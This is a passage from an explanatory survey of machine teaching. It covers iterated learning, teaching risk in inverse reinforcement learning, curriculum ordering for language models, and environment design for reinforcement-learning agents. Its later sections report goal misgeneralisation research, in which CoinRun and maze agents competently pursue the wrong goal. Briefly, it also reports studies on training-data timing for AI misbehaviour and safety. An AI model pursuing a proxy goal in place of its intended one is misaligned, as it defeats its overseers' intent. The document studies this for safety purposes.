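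The same paper shows how a group can become more confident than any of its members. Twelve jurors hear the same trial, and each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plaintiff should win. They vote in turn, each treating the previous vote as fresh evidence. The chance of a vote for the plaintiff rises to 67 per cent, because the jurors count the trial evidence more than once.

A learner might hear words from several teachers. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) simulated a large population with a prior of 0.6 for one of two languages and a slip rate of 5 per cent. When learners took three words from a single teacher, 60 per cent of the population ended up with the favoured language. When the words could come from three teachers, 98 per cent did. Each learner assumes that a single speaker produced all three words, so if she hears two words from one language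 and one from the other, she treats the evidence as 19 to 1 in favour of the first. This lets a majority grow from one generation to the next.

The first teachers regain some influence here, because the other language took over if fewer than about 45 per cent of the population spoke the favoured one at the start. With equal starting shares and five words per learner, a prior of 0.51 was enough to give the favoured language 99.7 per cent of the population. The outcome depended on which language the prior favoured, and hardly at all on how strongly. Smith suggests that a learner who realised she had several teachers might not amplify the majority in this way.

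**Languages that carry assumptions about the world.** Griffiths and Kalish assume that a learner can't tell anything about a language from the objects its speakers talk about. *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) drops this assumption. For example, a language with separate words for small and large things fits a world with few medium-sized things. Each learner can then use the world as evidence, and the chain ends near the average posterior that people would reach by looking at the world. If the prior odds are four to one for A, but what everyone sees favours B by eight to one, the posterior odds are two to one for B, and only a third of learners end up speaking A.

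Perfors and Navarro tested this with 36 squares that varied in size and shade. The first person in each chain learned a random three-letter word for each square, and the words that each person later typed became the next person's lesson. Some chains used a group of small squares and a group of large ones, while others used a dark group and a light group. After 20 people, the words divided the squares mainly by size in the chains with small and large groups, and mainly by shade in the chains with dark and light groups. Perfors and Navarro ran only two chains of each kind, but all four results matched their prediction.

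Learners may also receive more than examples from their predecessors. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* models learners who adopt the previous learner's beliefs as their prior, so knowledge can build up. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next, and the chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The players could write down what they had worked out and test the advice they received against the game.

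### When the learner can't see what the teacher cares about

A robot might learn a goal by watching someone pursue it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The robot infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then acts to earn it. This can fail if the robot lacks a sensor for something the teacher cares about. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, call this difference between teacher and learner a mismatch of worldviews.

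In one example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The teacher heads right and then alternates between the two best cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. The learner can detect only whether the agent is in the middle cell. An agent that headed left and alternated between the two worst cells would look the same to the learner, so the learner may faithfully imitate what it saw and average −0.75 per step.

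More demonstrations of the best behaviour don't help. A teacher who knows about the problem could alternate between the middle cell and the one to its right, which earns 0.25. The learner might still copy the mirror image, but it would then lose only 0.25 per step. The teacher therefore has to demonstrate something worse than her own best behaviour to protect a learner with poor eyesight.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call teaching risk, which is different from the teaching risk in Zhu and colleagues' optimisation problem. Let φ(s) be the list of features of a situation s, such as which cell the agent occupies. The true reward is w·φ(s), where the weights w express how much the teacher cares about each feature, scaled so that w has length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A is its worldview. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops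 the rest. The teaching risk is

ρ = the maximum of w·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Here v is a difference between two behaviours that the learner can't detect, and w·v is how much that difference matters to the teacher. The risk is 0 if the learner can detect everything the teacher cares about and 1 if the learner can detect none of it. In the row of cells the risk is 1, because the only cell the learner can detect has a reward of zero.

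A small risk comes with a guarantee. Add up the features an agent meets over time, counting later steps less, and call the result its feature totals. If the learner matches the teacher's totals to within ε in the features it can see, then

difference in true reward < ε ÷ σ + ρ × D

where D is the largest possible distance between the totals of any two behaviours, and σ measures how strongly the learner's view registers the differences that it can detect at all. Better imitation reduces the first term. It can't reduce ρ, which depends only on what the learner sees and what the teacher values.

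The teacher can reduce ρ by teaching features first, for example by installing a sensor in a car or pointing out something a person had overlooked. In the row of cells, a sensor for the rightmost cell reduces the risk from 1 to 0.77, and adding one for the leftmost cell reduces it to 0.45. A single sensor for the agent's position along the row would reduce it to zero, because the reward rises evenly with position.

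The guarantee is cautious, because a learner can do well even when the risk is high. With just the sensor for the rightmost cell, the risk is still 0.77, but the learner can match the teacher's totals only by doing exactly what she does. In simulations on larger grids, Haug and colleagues found that learners often did well at fairly high risk, but their results varied less as the risk fell. A teacher who always added the feature that reduced the risk most did much better than one who added features at random. She did almost as well as a teacher who simulated the learner's training with each available feature, which took far more computing time and required knowing the learner's algorithm.

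### When the learner has preferences of its own

A learner may see everything the teacher values and still not want to copy her. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, give the example of a robot showing a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. Their experiments used a grid with stars worth 1 point, plus signs worth 0.9 and dots worth 0.2. The best policy was to go to the nearest star and stay there, since each object reappeared after the agent collected it. But some learners avoided certain coloured cells, which lay close to the stars.

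A teacher who ignores this goes straight to a star. The learner tries to match her as closely as its preferences allow, stays away from the stars and never finds out that plus signs are worth nearly as much. A learner-aware teacher shows it the plus signs instead. Averaged over ten random grids, the learners earned the following rewards:

| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores preferences | Teacher allows for them |
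|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Cells close to the stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| A wide area around the stars and plus signs | 0.00 | 1.30 |

A teacher who fully knows a learner's firm limits can look for the best behaviour within them and demonstrate it. This never does worse than demonstrating the best behaviour overall and leaving the learner to find the closest behaviour it will accept.

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preferences and gets no feedback can't in general do better than by ignoring them. But she can watch what the learner does after each demonstration and adjust the next one. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that one such method gets as close as the teacher likes to the best result the learner's limits allow. The teacher chooses the goal, but the learner's preferences determine how much of it she can achieve.

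### Which prior prevails

| Situation | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|
| One teacher gives many informative examples of a target the learner can represent | The teacher's target |
| The examples fit two hypotheses equally well | The learner's prior |
| The target lies outside the learner's hypothesis space | The learner's limits, with the teacher choosing among what remains |
| A long chain of learners who share a prior and sample from their posteriors | The shared prior, though the first teacher's influence may last for hundreds of generations |
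| A chain of learners who adopt the most probable hypothesis | The rate of errors and the overlap between hypotheses, with the prior exaggerated or without effect |
| A chain of learners with different priors | Mostly the strongest priors |
| Learners with several teachers each | The early majority and the direction of the shared prior |
| Every learner also observes the world | The shared prior combined with that evidence |
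| The learner can't see what the teacher values | The learner's worldview, until the teacher adds the missing features |
| The learner has firm preferences | The teacher's goal, within the learner's limits |

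## Does the order of examples change what is learned, or only how fast?

Suppose the child learning language A or B hears two B words and one A word. Her odds in favour of B start at 1 to 4. Each B word multiplies the odds by nine, and each A word divides them by nine. If the B words come first, the odds go to 9 to 4, then 81 to 4, then back to 9 to 4. If the A word comes first, they go to 1 to 36, then 1 to 4, then 9 to 4. Either way she ends up about 69 per cent sure of B.

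The same holds for any number of examples, because Bayes' rule gives each one its own factor:

P(h | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(h) × P(d₁ | h) × … × P(dₙ | h)

Order does affect what she believes during the lesson. After two words she is 95 per cent sure of B in the first case and 20 per cent sure in the second, so a teacher who can end the lesson early can still use order to influence what she concludes.

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent of each other once the hypothesis is fixed. If the learner thinks the teacher chose the second example in response to the first, the second example's factor becomes P(d₂ | h, d₁), and order can matter even to a perfect Bayesian. This happened in the switching game, where learners asked why a teacher had used her second turn to repeat the first.

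### A learner that moves one step at a time

A neural network doesn't keep a running product of likelihoods. Each of its gradient steps starts from wherever the last one ended.

The order of examples can change what a learner concludes. Suppose a learner has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0 and has to match a series of targets. Its loss is half the squared error, so a gradient step of size 0.5 moves it halfway to each target. If it sees the target 0 and then 1, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. If it sees 1 and then 0, it moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25.

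The effect depends on the step sizes:

| Step sizes | Result after 0, then 1 | Result after 1, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1, then 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The later example has more influence when the steps are equal, but the earlier one has more if the second step is much smaller. In the last row, the learner computes an ordinary average, so order makes no difference.

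Repeating the pair with small steps also weakens the effect of order. After many passes through the pair with a step size of 0.5, the learner ends near ⅔ when 1 comes last and near ⅓ when 0 comes last. With a step size of 0.01, it ends within 0.003 of ½ in either order.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Free-Recipe Limit* that order stops mattering for a simplified linear learner under ideal conditions. They illustrate these conditions with a student who can reread two textbooks until nothing changes. The books never contradict each other, and he can remember one thing without forgetting another. Real learners run out of time, meet conflicting material and forget, so order may still affect what they learn.

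Order could therefore affect how fast a learner improves, its final accuracy, how well it remembers early material compared with recent material, and which of several equally accurate solutions it reaches. A teacher may move the learner towards her own outlook if her last lessons displace earlier ones, or if the order determines which answer it reaches among those a test would score the same. Saving time or raising accuracy alone doesn't have this effect.

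### Choosing the next example from the learner's state

A teacher who can watch a gradient learner change doesn't need to plan the whole lesson in advance. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, study a teacher who picks one example at a time. The learner has parameters w and a step size η, and the teacher wants it to reach w*. After each example the learner takes a gradient step, new w = w − ηg, where g is the loss's rate of change with each parameter. The squared distance to the target then becomes

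|new w − w*|² = |w − w*|² + η²|g|² − 2η(w − w*)·g

Liu and colleagues call |g|² the difficulty of the example and (w − w*)·g its usefulness. The teacher picks the example that minimizes the sum of the last two terms, so she looks for examples that are useful but not too difficult. Difficulty matters more when the step size is large, because a hard example can then move the learner past its target.

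Suppose the learner fits y = θx, the target slope is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is again half the squared error. An honest teacher shows points on the true line, and each point multiplies the learner's remaining error by 1 − 0.1x². The learner needs 44 examples at x = 1 to reduce its error to a hundredth of its initial size, but only ten at x = 2. A single point at x = 3.16 takes it almost exactly to the target, while a point at x = 5 makes it overshoot and leaves an error 1.5 times as large as before.

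Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the target grows only as log(1/ε). In the example with x = 2, each further decimal place of precision takes four or five more examples. A learner that draws noisy examples at random usually needs to multiply its total number of examples by at least ten for each further decimal place.

The full speed-up requires a teacher who knows the learner's parameters, loss function and step size, and who has examples that can push the learner in every direction it needs to go. Liu and colleagues also designed teachers who see only the learner's answers. These teachers were also usually faster than random teaching, although one did poorly with a support vector machine.

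In their experiments, a control learner received the examples the teacher had selected, but in random order. For all three types of linear model tested, it learned more slowly than the learner that received them in the teacher's order, so the order helped as well as the selection. Because each of these models has a single best solution, the order mainly affected speed.

### Easy examples first

When this teacher taught a program to recognise handwritten digits, she usually started with clear ones and moved on to harder ones. The idea is much older. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman found that a network that had failed to learn an artificial grammar from complex sentences succeeded when simple sentences came first, and he wrote about "the importance of starting small". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed the idea as "curriculum learning" in 2009. One justification is that easy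 examples may keep a network from getting stuck in a poor solution that no small step can improve.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested curriculum learning on more than 25,000 networks that classified photographs. They scored each photograph by how reliably networks could classify it after training on other photographs. They then trained networks on a small set that grew over time, starting with the easiest photographs, the hardest or a random selection. They tried 180 schedules for this growth and repeated each three times.

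With ordinary training time and correct labels, none of the three orders significantly beat standard training. Many timetables beat the average standard run, but the best of 180 can be expected to have some advantage over an average. That advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues also picked the best from an equally large number of standard runs.

Easy-first training did help when training was cut from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, and when between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels were scrambled. But at 20 and 60 per cent, the best timetables never reached the mislabelled pictures, so their benefit came from leaving those pictures out.

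Similar networks also learned the same pictures early and the same ones late, even when all the pictures were available from the start. Showing easy pictures first hardly changed this order, which may be one reason easy-first training made so little difference. But showing hard pictures first made the networks learn some of them sooner.

### How people order a lesson

Human teachers also often begin with clear cases. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs along a scale from least to most graspable and labelled each "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up cards for the robot one at a time and were told to use as few as they thought necessary. The robot followed them with its gaze but learned nothing.

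Nobody started with the two objects on either side of the boundary, which are the ones a teacher following the theory of the teaching dimension would have shown. Twenty people started with the object they considered most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Fourteen sequences mostly worked inwards from the two extremes, fourteen moved along the scale from one end, and three used only graspable objects.

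Starting at the extremes makes sense if the robot doesn't yet know that graspability is the feature that matters. Suppose it considers several features, such as colour and weight, and picks at random among the rules that fit the cards so far. Let a be the graspability of the positive card and b that of the negative one, with the true boundary at ½, and let c be the total difference between the cards in all irrelevant features. Khan and colleagues show that the robot's expected error after two cards is

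[(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] ÷ [2(a − b + c)]

If c is 1, two cards at the boundary leave an error of 50 per cent, no better than guessing, because they differ almost entirely in features that don't matter. Cards from the two extremes reduce the error to 37.5 per cent. If c is 0, graspability is the only feature, and the boundary cards bring the error close to zero while the extreme cards leave it at 25 per cent. The best order therefore depends on what the learner might mistakenly pay attention to.

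There is some evidence that people learn better this way too. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese listeners became better at telling English "r" and "l" apart if their training began with exaggerated versions of the sounds. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) compares a mathematical model with earlier psychology experiments and finds that, in some conditions, a curriculum helps most when the task is moderately difficult.

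### Ordering the text for a language model

Language models resemble the short-training case in Wu and colleagues' experiments, because they are usually trained on each text only once. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (*Beyond Random Sampling*, 2025) trained more than 200 models with up to three billion parameters, ordering the training text by six measures of difficulty. The better curricula matched random ordering's best score in 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps. In the strict easy-to-hard test, most of this lead had disappeared by the end of training. A curriculum followed by training on randomly ordered text gave a more lasting gain of up to 3.5 per cent.

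Zhang and colleagues used a constant learning rate, or step size. Most developers reduce it towards the end of training, because smaller steps average out the noise from individual batches. This reduction affects which order of examples is best.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They sorted the texts from lowest to highest quality. This order clearly beat random order when the learning rate stayed constant. But when the learning rate fell almost to zero, the best texts changed the model very little, and the advantage disappeared. The sorted order then averaged 50.3 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 50.6 for random order.

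They recovered the benefit by lowering the learning rate only to about a third of its peak and averaging the parameters from several late stages of training. With both changes, the sorted order beat standard training by 1.64 percentage points.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that the best order can reverse when the learning rate schedule changes. Models were first trained on general web text, then given a fixed amount of mathematical text during a second period. If the learning rate fell throughout the second period, the models learned the mathematics better when it came early, mixed with web text. If the learning rate stayed constant, they learned it better when it all came at the end. The one-parameter learner shows the same reversal, since the target 1 has more influence when it comes second if the steps are equal, but when it comes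 first if they shrink.

In all 19 series of tests, which included two types of model, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end. Similarly, in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated text in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly reduced the score when the rate had been falling all along. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also finds that the best place for high-quality text can be well before the end of training.

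In other experiments, order made little difference to final accuracy. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports perplexities of 7.67, 7.69 and 7.70 for three orders of the same early training texts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by word frequency, by the variety of verbs, or by the age at which people learn the words. Sorting made late training more stable for models with up to 160 million parameters, but the differences had largely disappeared at 410 million.

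Ordering examples may help more when the dataset is small. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders texts by their estimated influence on the model's training and beats random order by up to 12 percentage points for one type of model and up to 5 for another.

The evidence that order can speed up learning is fairly strong, since both proofs and large experiments support it. The evidence that order improves final accuracy is mixed. The gains are often small and depend on the learning rate, and the pretraining experiments here only used models with up to a few billion parameters.

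### What the learner saw last

Researchers have known for about forty years that networks often forget earlier material when they train on something new. This forgetting is easiest to see by comparing blocked training, which finishes one subject before starting the next, with mixed training, which alternates between them.

Chen and colleagues compared mixed and blocked training in 761 fine-tuning runs on language models, using different skills from competition mathematics. Mixed training scored 4.8 percentage points higher on average, and higher in 17 of 18 comparisons. About three quarters of the difference came from the blocked models forgetting the skill they had learned first, so testing only the most recent skill would have missed most of the effect.

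The order of the skills was much harder to link to the result. The largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points, which looked reliable after three runs. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, the difference was 1 point in the same direction and then 1.5 points in the other. The better order could also switch several times within a single run, so the result depended on when it was measured. By comparison, doubling the training data reliably added about 4.6 points.

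People may respond differently to blocked and mixed practice, partly because they can notice that the subject has changed. Mixed practice is often harder at the time but can help them in later tests. Young children also arrange much of their own experience in blocks. Liu and colleagues examined video from a camera worn by an infant playing with toys and found that the child looked at the same object for long stretches. Their teaching program chose similar sequences, and an artificial learner trained on them learned faster than one given random pictures.

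Material seen late in training can also affect behaviour that depends more on values than on mathematics. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added texts about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems at different points in a language model's training. Adding the texts late had a larger effect on how often the model itself behaved badly than spreading them throughout, at least before it was trained as an assistant.

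But what a model learns early may last longer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which early exposure made what a model had learned more resistant to later fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing safety-related texts at the start of training, after 20 per cent of it and after 60 per cent. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often produced the safest models. With a method that steers generation away from text the model recognises as harmful, introducing the texts from the start worked best. However, models that started earlier also saw more safety-related text, so the study can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

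A model can retain traces of the order even after further training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six datasets in turn. The model's internal activity then showed which material it had seen more recently. Thirty more passes through all the data, mixed together, didn't remove this signal, although this training didn't reward the model for keeping it.

Strong evidence shows that blocked training can make a network forget. There is less evidence on how long a late lesson about values would last, and later training can displace it too.

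### When two answers are equally good

An accuracy test can't show which of two equally correct answers a teacher has favoured. Chen and colleagues randomly split a set of mathematics problems into two halves. The solutions in each half used a different convention for writing answers, and both conventions were correct. One group of models trained on the first half and then the second, while another trained on both mixed together.

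The models hardly differed in mathematical ability, but the share of answers in one of the conventions changed by about 27 percentage points in one set of problems and 44 in another. When both halves used the same convention, the corresponding change was only half a point. According to Chen and colleagues' theory, when the conventions conflict, the last block determines which one the model follows, whereas mixed training leads to a compromise in proportion to the number of examples of each. The effect didn't appear in a harder set of problems where the conventions didn't conflict.

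This is the clearest evidence that the arrangement of examples can pass on a teacher's preference without making the learner less accurate. The effect appeared in a second family of models and in repeated runs, but the setting was narrow, and the researchers had constructed every conflict that produced the effect. They have not shown that order would decide between two political outlooks or moral views in the same way.

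Elgaar and Amiri's results suggest that order can also leave models with different strengths. Sorting texts by verb variety improved performance on one kind of question grammar by about nine percentage points on average, but did not help the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency reduced performance on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14 points. But sorting also changed when the models saw computer code, medical writing and ordinary web pages, so verb variety and word frequency may not have caused these differences.

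Chen and colleagues removed the conflict between conventions by stating in each training problem which one the answer should use. The arrangement of the examples then no longer made a difference. The model could learn both conventions and when to use each, so what it learned from the last block no longer had to replace what it had learned earlier.

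## How do chosen training environments shape what an agent pursues?

Unlike the models that practised both answer conventions, an agent that learns by acting may never meet a case that separates two goals.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A teacher can influence the agent by choosing the environment, even without changing the reward formula, because the agent earns rewards only in situations it encounters. If pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward in all of those situations, the rewards do not favor the intended goal.

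### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

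Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an unskilled one.

The reward formula was correct in every level, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same 10 points throughout training. The agent's inductive biases therefore determined which goal it pursued, as a learner's prior does when two hypotheses fit the examples equally well.

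In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often an agent missed a moved coin. Over 50,000 test levels, it failed to collect the coin in 41 per cent. Because the coin often lies on the way, a program that moved and jumped to the right at random missed it in only 44.5 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

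Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better with moved coins when just 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and better still with more. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. A maze game took more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near one corner of the maze, the agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

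Two of their other tests show that training levels may determine little about what an agent pursues. In one, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. In the other, the researchers let CoinRun agents walk through the wall at the end of the level. Each agent has one network that picks actions and another that estimates future reward. The reward estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agents kept going through it in all 114 trials, so the same levels had taught the two networks different wrong goals.

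A teacher can also settle which goal an agent should pursue by asking a person directly. Armstrong and colleagues, whose company sells the method they tested, let an agent explore 50 levels where the coins had been moved and there were no rewards. Their program then produced two candidate goals and showed a person a picture of each. After one answer from the person and some further training, the agent collected 72 per cent of moved coins, up from 59 per cent. The answer explicitly labelled which goal to value, so the improvement didn't come from the choice of levels alone.

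Researchers are still working out how to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn to pursue one object and then another, because developers also train language models in stages.

### A program that designs the levels

Moving the coin is an easy fix, but a teacher may not think of it, as in the example of the geologist and her dark basalt. In automatic environment design, a person specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program picks the levels.

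The program needs some measure of which levels are worth practising. If it places walls at random, it will rarely build anything like a real maze. If it earns points whenever the agent fails, it will learn to wall in the goal so that no one can reach it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid both problems by adding a second agent as a rival to the learner. Their method, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

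1. The designer program places the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The learner and the rival each attempt the maze several times.
3. The computer subtracts the learner's average score from the rival's best score. The difference is an estimate of the learner's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible score.
4. Training rewards the designer and the rival for a larger difference, and the learner for a smaller one.

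Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.01 for each step it takes, and 0 if it never gets there.

| Maze | Learner's score | Rival's score | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve it in 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the rival solves it, in 30 steps | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the rival solves it, in 60 steps | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No path leads to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

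The designer gets no reward for impossible mazes and the most reward for the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve. Once the learner has mastered that maze, the designer has to find a harder one. The mazes therefore progress from easy to hard without anyone planning the order.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner's policy minimises its largest possible regret if the designer and the rival jointly respond as well as possible to the learner, and the learner does the same to them. Real training may never reach that point, but their agents still did better than others in hand-drawn mazes they had never seen. They solved one labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts and a harder maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained by a purely hostile designer solved them in 10 and 0 per cent of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

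### Finding the levels that separate two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked whether choosing levels by regret also helps an agent learn the right goal. One of their agents is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of levels, and a mouse scores 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may produce this mouse. But its regret is 1 in every level where the cheese has moved. A program that picks high-regret levels will therefore keep showing those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

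Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training stops within ε of the best average score, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever at most a fraction ε of the levels separate the two goals. If training instead reduces the agent's largest regret to ε, the agent will score within ε of the best possible average on any mix of the levels considered, however rare some were in training.

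In the experiments, ordinary training on random levels taught the mouse to run to the corner unless about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods needed 1 per cent or less of such levels to prevent this. But in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one of these methods did worse than training on random levels. It estimated the best possible score from the best the agent had achieved, and where chests were scarce, the agent seldom opened enough of them by chance for the estimate to be accurate. The method was far more reliable when the researchers supplied the true best score.

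The regret-based programs also can't show levels they are unable to produce. If the cheese is always in the corner and the program can only replay old levels, the mouse won't learn to pursue the cheese rather than the corner. A program that could edit levels by moving the cheese solved the problem even when it started with no helpful levels. So a person still influences the agent's goal by deciding what the program may change. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, which the reward's author may not have considered.

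### When a curriculum distorts beliefs about chance

A program that keeps picking unusual levels for training can give the agent a false idea of how common they are, even if every level is possible and every reward is correct. Suppose an object is hidden on the left or the right, and the agent can look on only one side. The object is on the left in 40 per cent of real levels but in 70 per cent of the training levels. The agent learns to go left every time, so it finds the object in 40 per cent of real levels. It would have found it in 60 per cent by always going right.

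If the agent could see the object, it would go to it, and the mix of training levels would do no harm. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that, as long as every real situation can occur in training, a skewed mix of levels matters only when the best action depends on something the agent can't work out from what it has observed. In Bayesian terms, the curriculum changes the agent's prior, and in these cases its observations don't give it enough information to correct the change.

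In one experiment, an agent passes through up to eight rooms and then has to eat either an apple or a banana. The apple is the right choice in 70 per cent of levels and earns 3 points, while the banana is right in 30 per cent and earns 10. Always choosing the banana therefore earns 3 points on average, against 2.1 for the apple. But if a curriculum makes the apple right in more than 77 per cent of levels, always choosing the apple earns more in training. A regret-based curriculum kept changing which fruit was the better choice, and its agent did worst. Agents trained on random levels had trouble learning to get through the rooms. Agents did best when the curriculum chose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at the original 70/30 odds.

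This simple fix works less well if the agent needs practice with the rare event itself. Jiang and colleagues' second test was a driving game in which the car can hit invisible patches of ice. Ice covers about 6 per cent of the road on average, so an agent trained at those odds gets little practice on it. Their correction, called SAMPLR, still trains the agent on the icy roads the curriculum selects but changes what it learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's position and speed, then redraws the ice using the true odds, updated for what the agent has seen so far. The agent learns from the result of its action in this second simulator.

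In the hidden-object example, the curriculum could still choose which levels to practise, but the correction would pick the object's side at random each time, with a 40 per cent chance of left. The agent would then earn more by going right, so it would learn to do that.

The table gives average scores on a set of long Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not seen in training.

| Ice on the road | Random roads | Curriculum, uncorrected | Curriculum, ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
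|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR made the agent better on very icy roads without making it too cautious on ordinary ones. The uncorrected curriculum did worst in every row, even though it showed the agent less ice than random roads did. This was probably because drivers can score more on clear roads and so have more points to lose there. A teacher who expected a regret-based curriculum to make the driver timid would have been wrong about the direction of the distortion.

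The correction requires a simulator that can return to an exact state and someone who knows or can estimate the true odds. A teacher who is wrong about how often roads freeze would pass that mistake on to the agent.

### Letting a language model judge what is interesting

Regret measures how much an agent could improve at a task, but not whether the task is worth learning. Learning progress, another common measure, has the same limitation. It favours tasks where the agent's success rate is changing, and an agent could make progress forever by arranging cutlery in slightly different ways.

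Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, use a language model to judge which tasks would be interesting for an agent to learn next. The model was trained on a large amount of human writing, in which people often say what they find interesting or boring. The program gives the model a description of the game and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, then prompts it to identify which other tasks would be interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the program divides that task's chance of being selected by a thousand, then rescales all the chances to add up to one.

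The agent never sees the model's judgments of which tasks are interesting, and it earns the same reward for completing a boring task as an interesting one. A human sense of what matters therefore influences the agent through the tasks it practices, without anyone labeling outcomes as valuable or worthless.

In the first test, the agent had to gather materials and make tools in a simple version of the game Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood) and 1,023 impossible ones. The second test used 1,364 tasks in a small world of rooms. In the third, set in a simulated kitchen, the language model invented the tasks itself. The table shows how many tasks the agents learned.

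| How the program chose tasks | Minecraft-like game, all tasks | Interesting tasks only | Rooms | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The agent that practised mostly interesting tasks also learned more of the boring ones, since an agent that can collect wood can usually collect three pieces. However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks in the Minecraft-like game were boring. The result shows that the language model's judgments about repetition matched theirs, and that avoiding repetition helps. It provides less evidence about cases where people disagree over what is worth doing.

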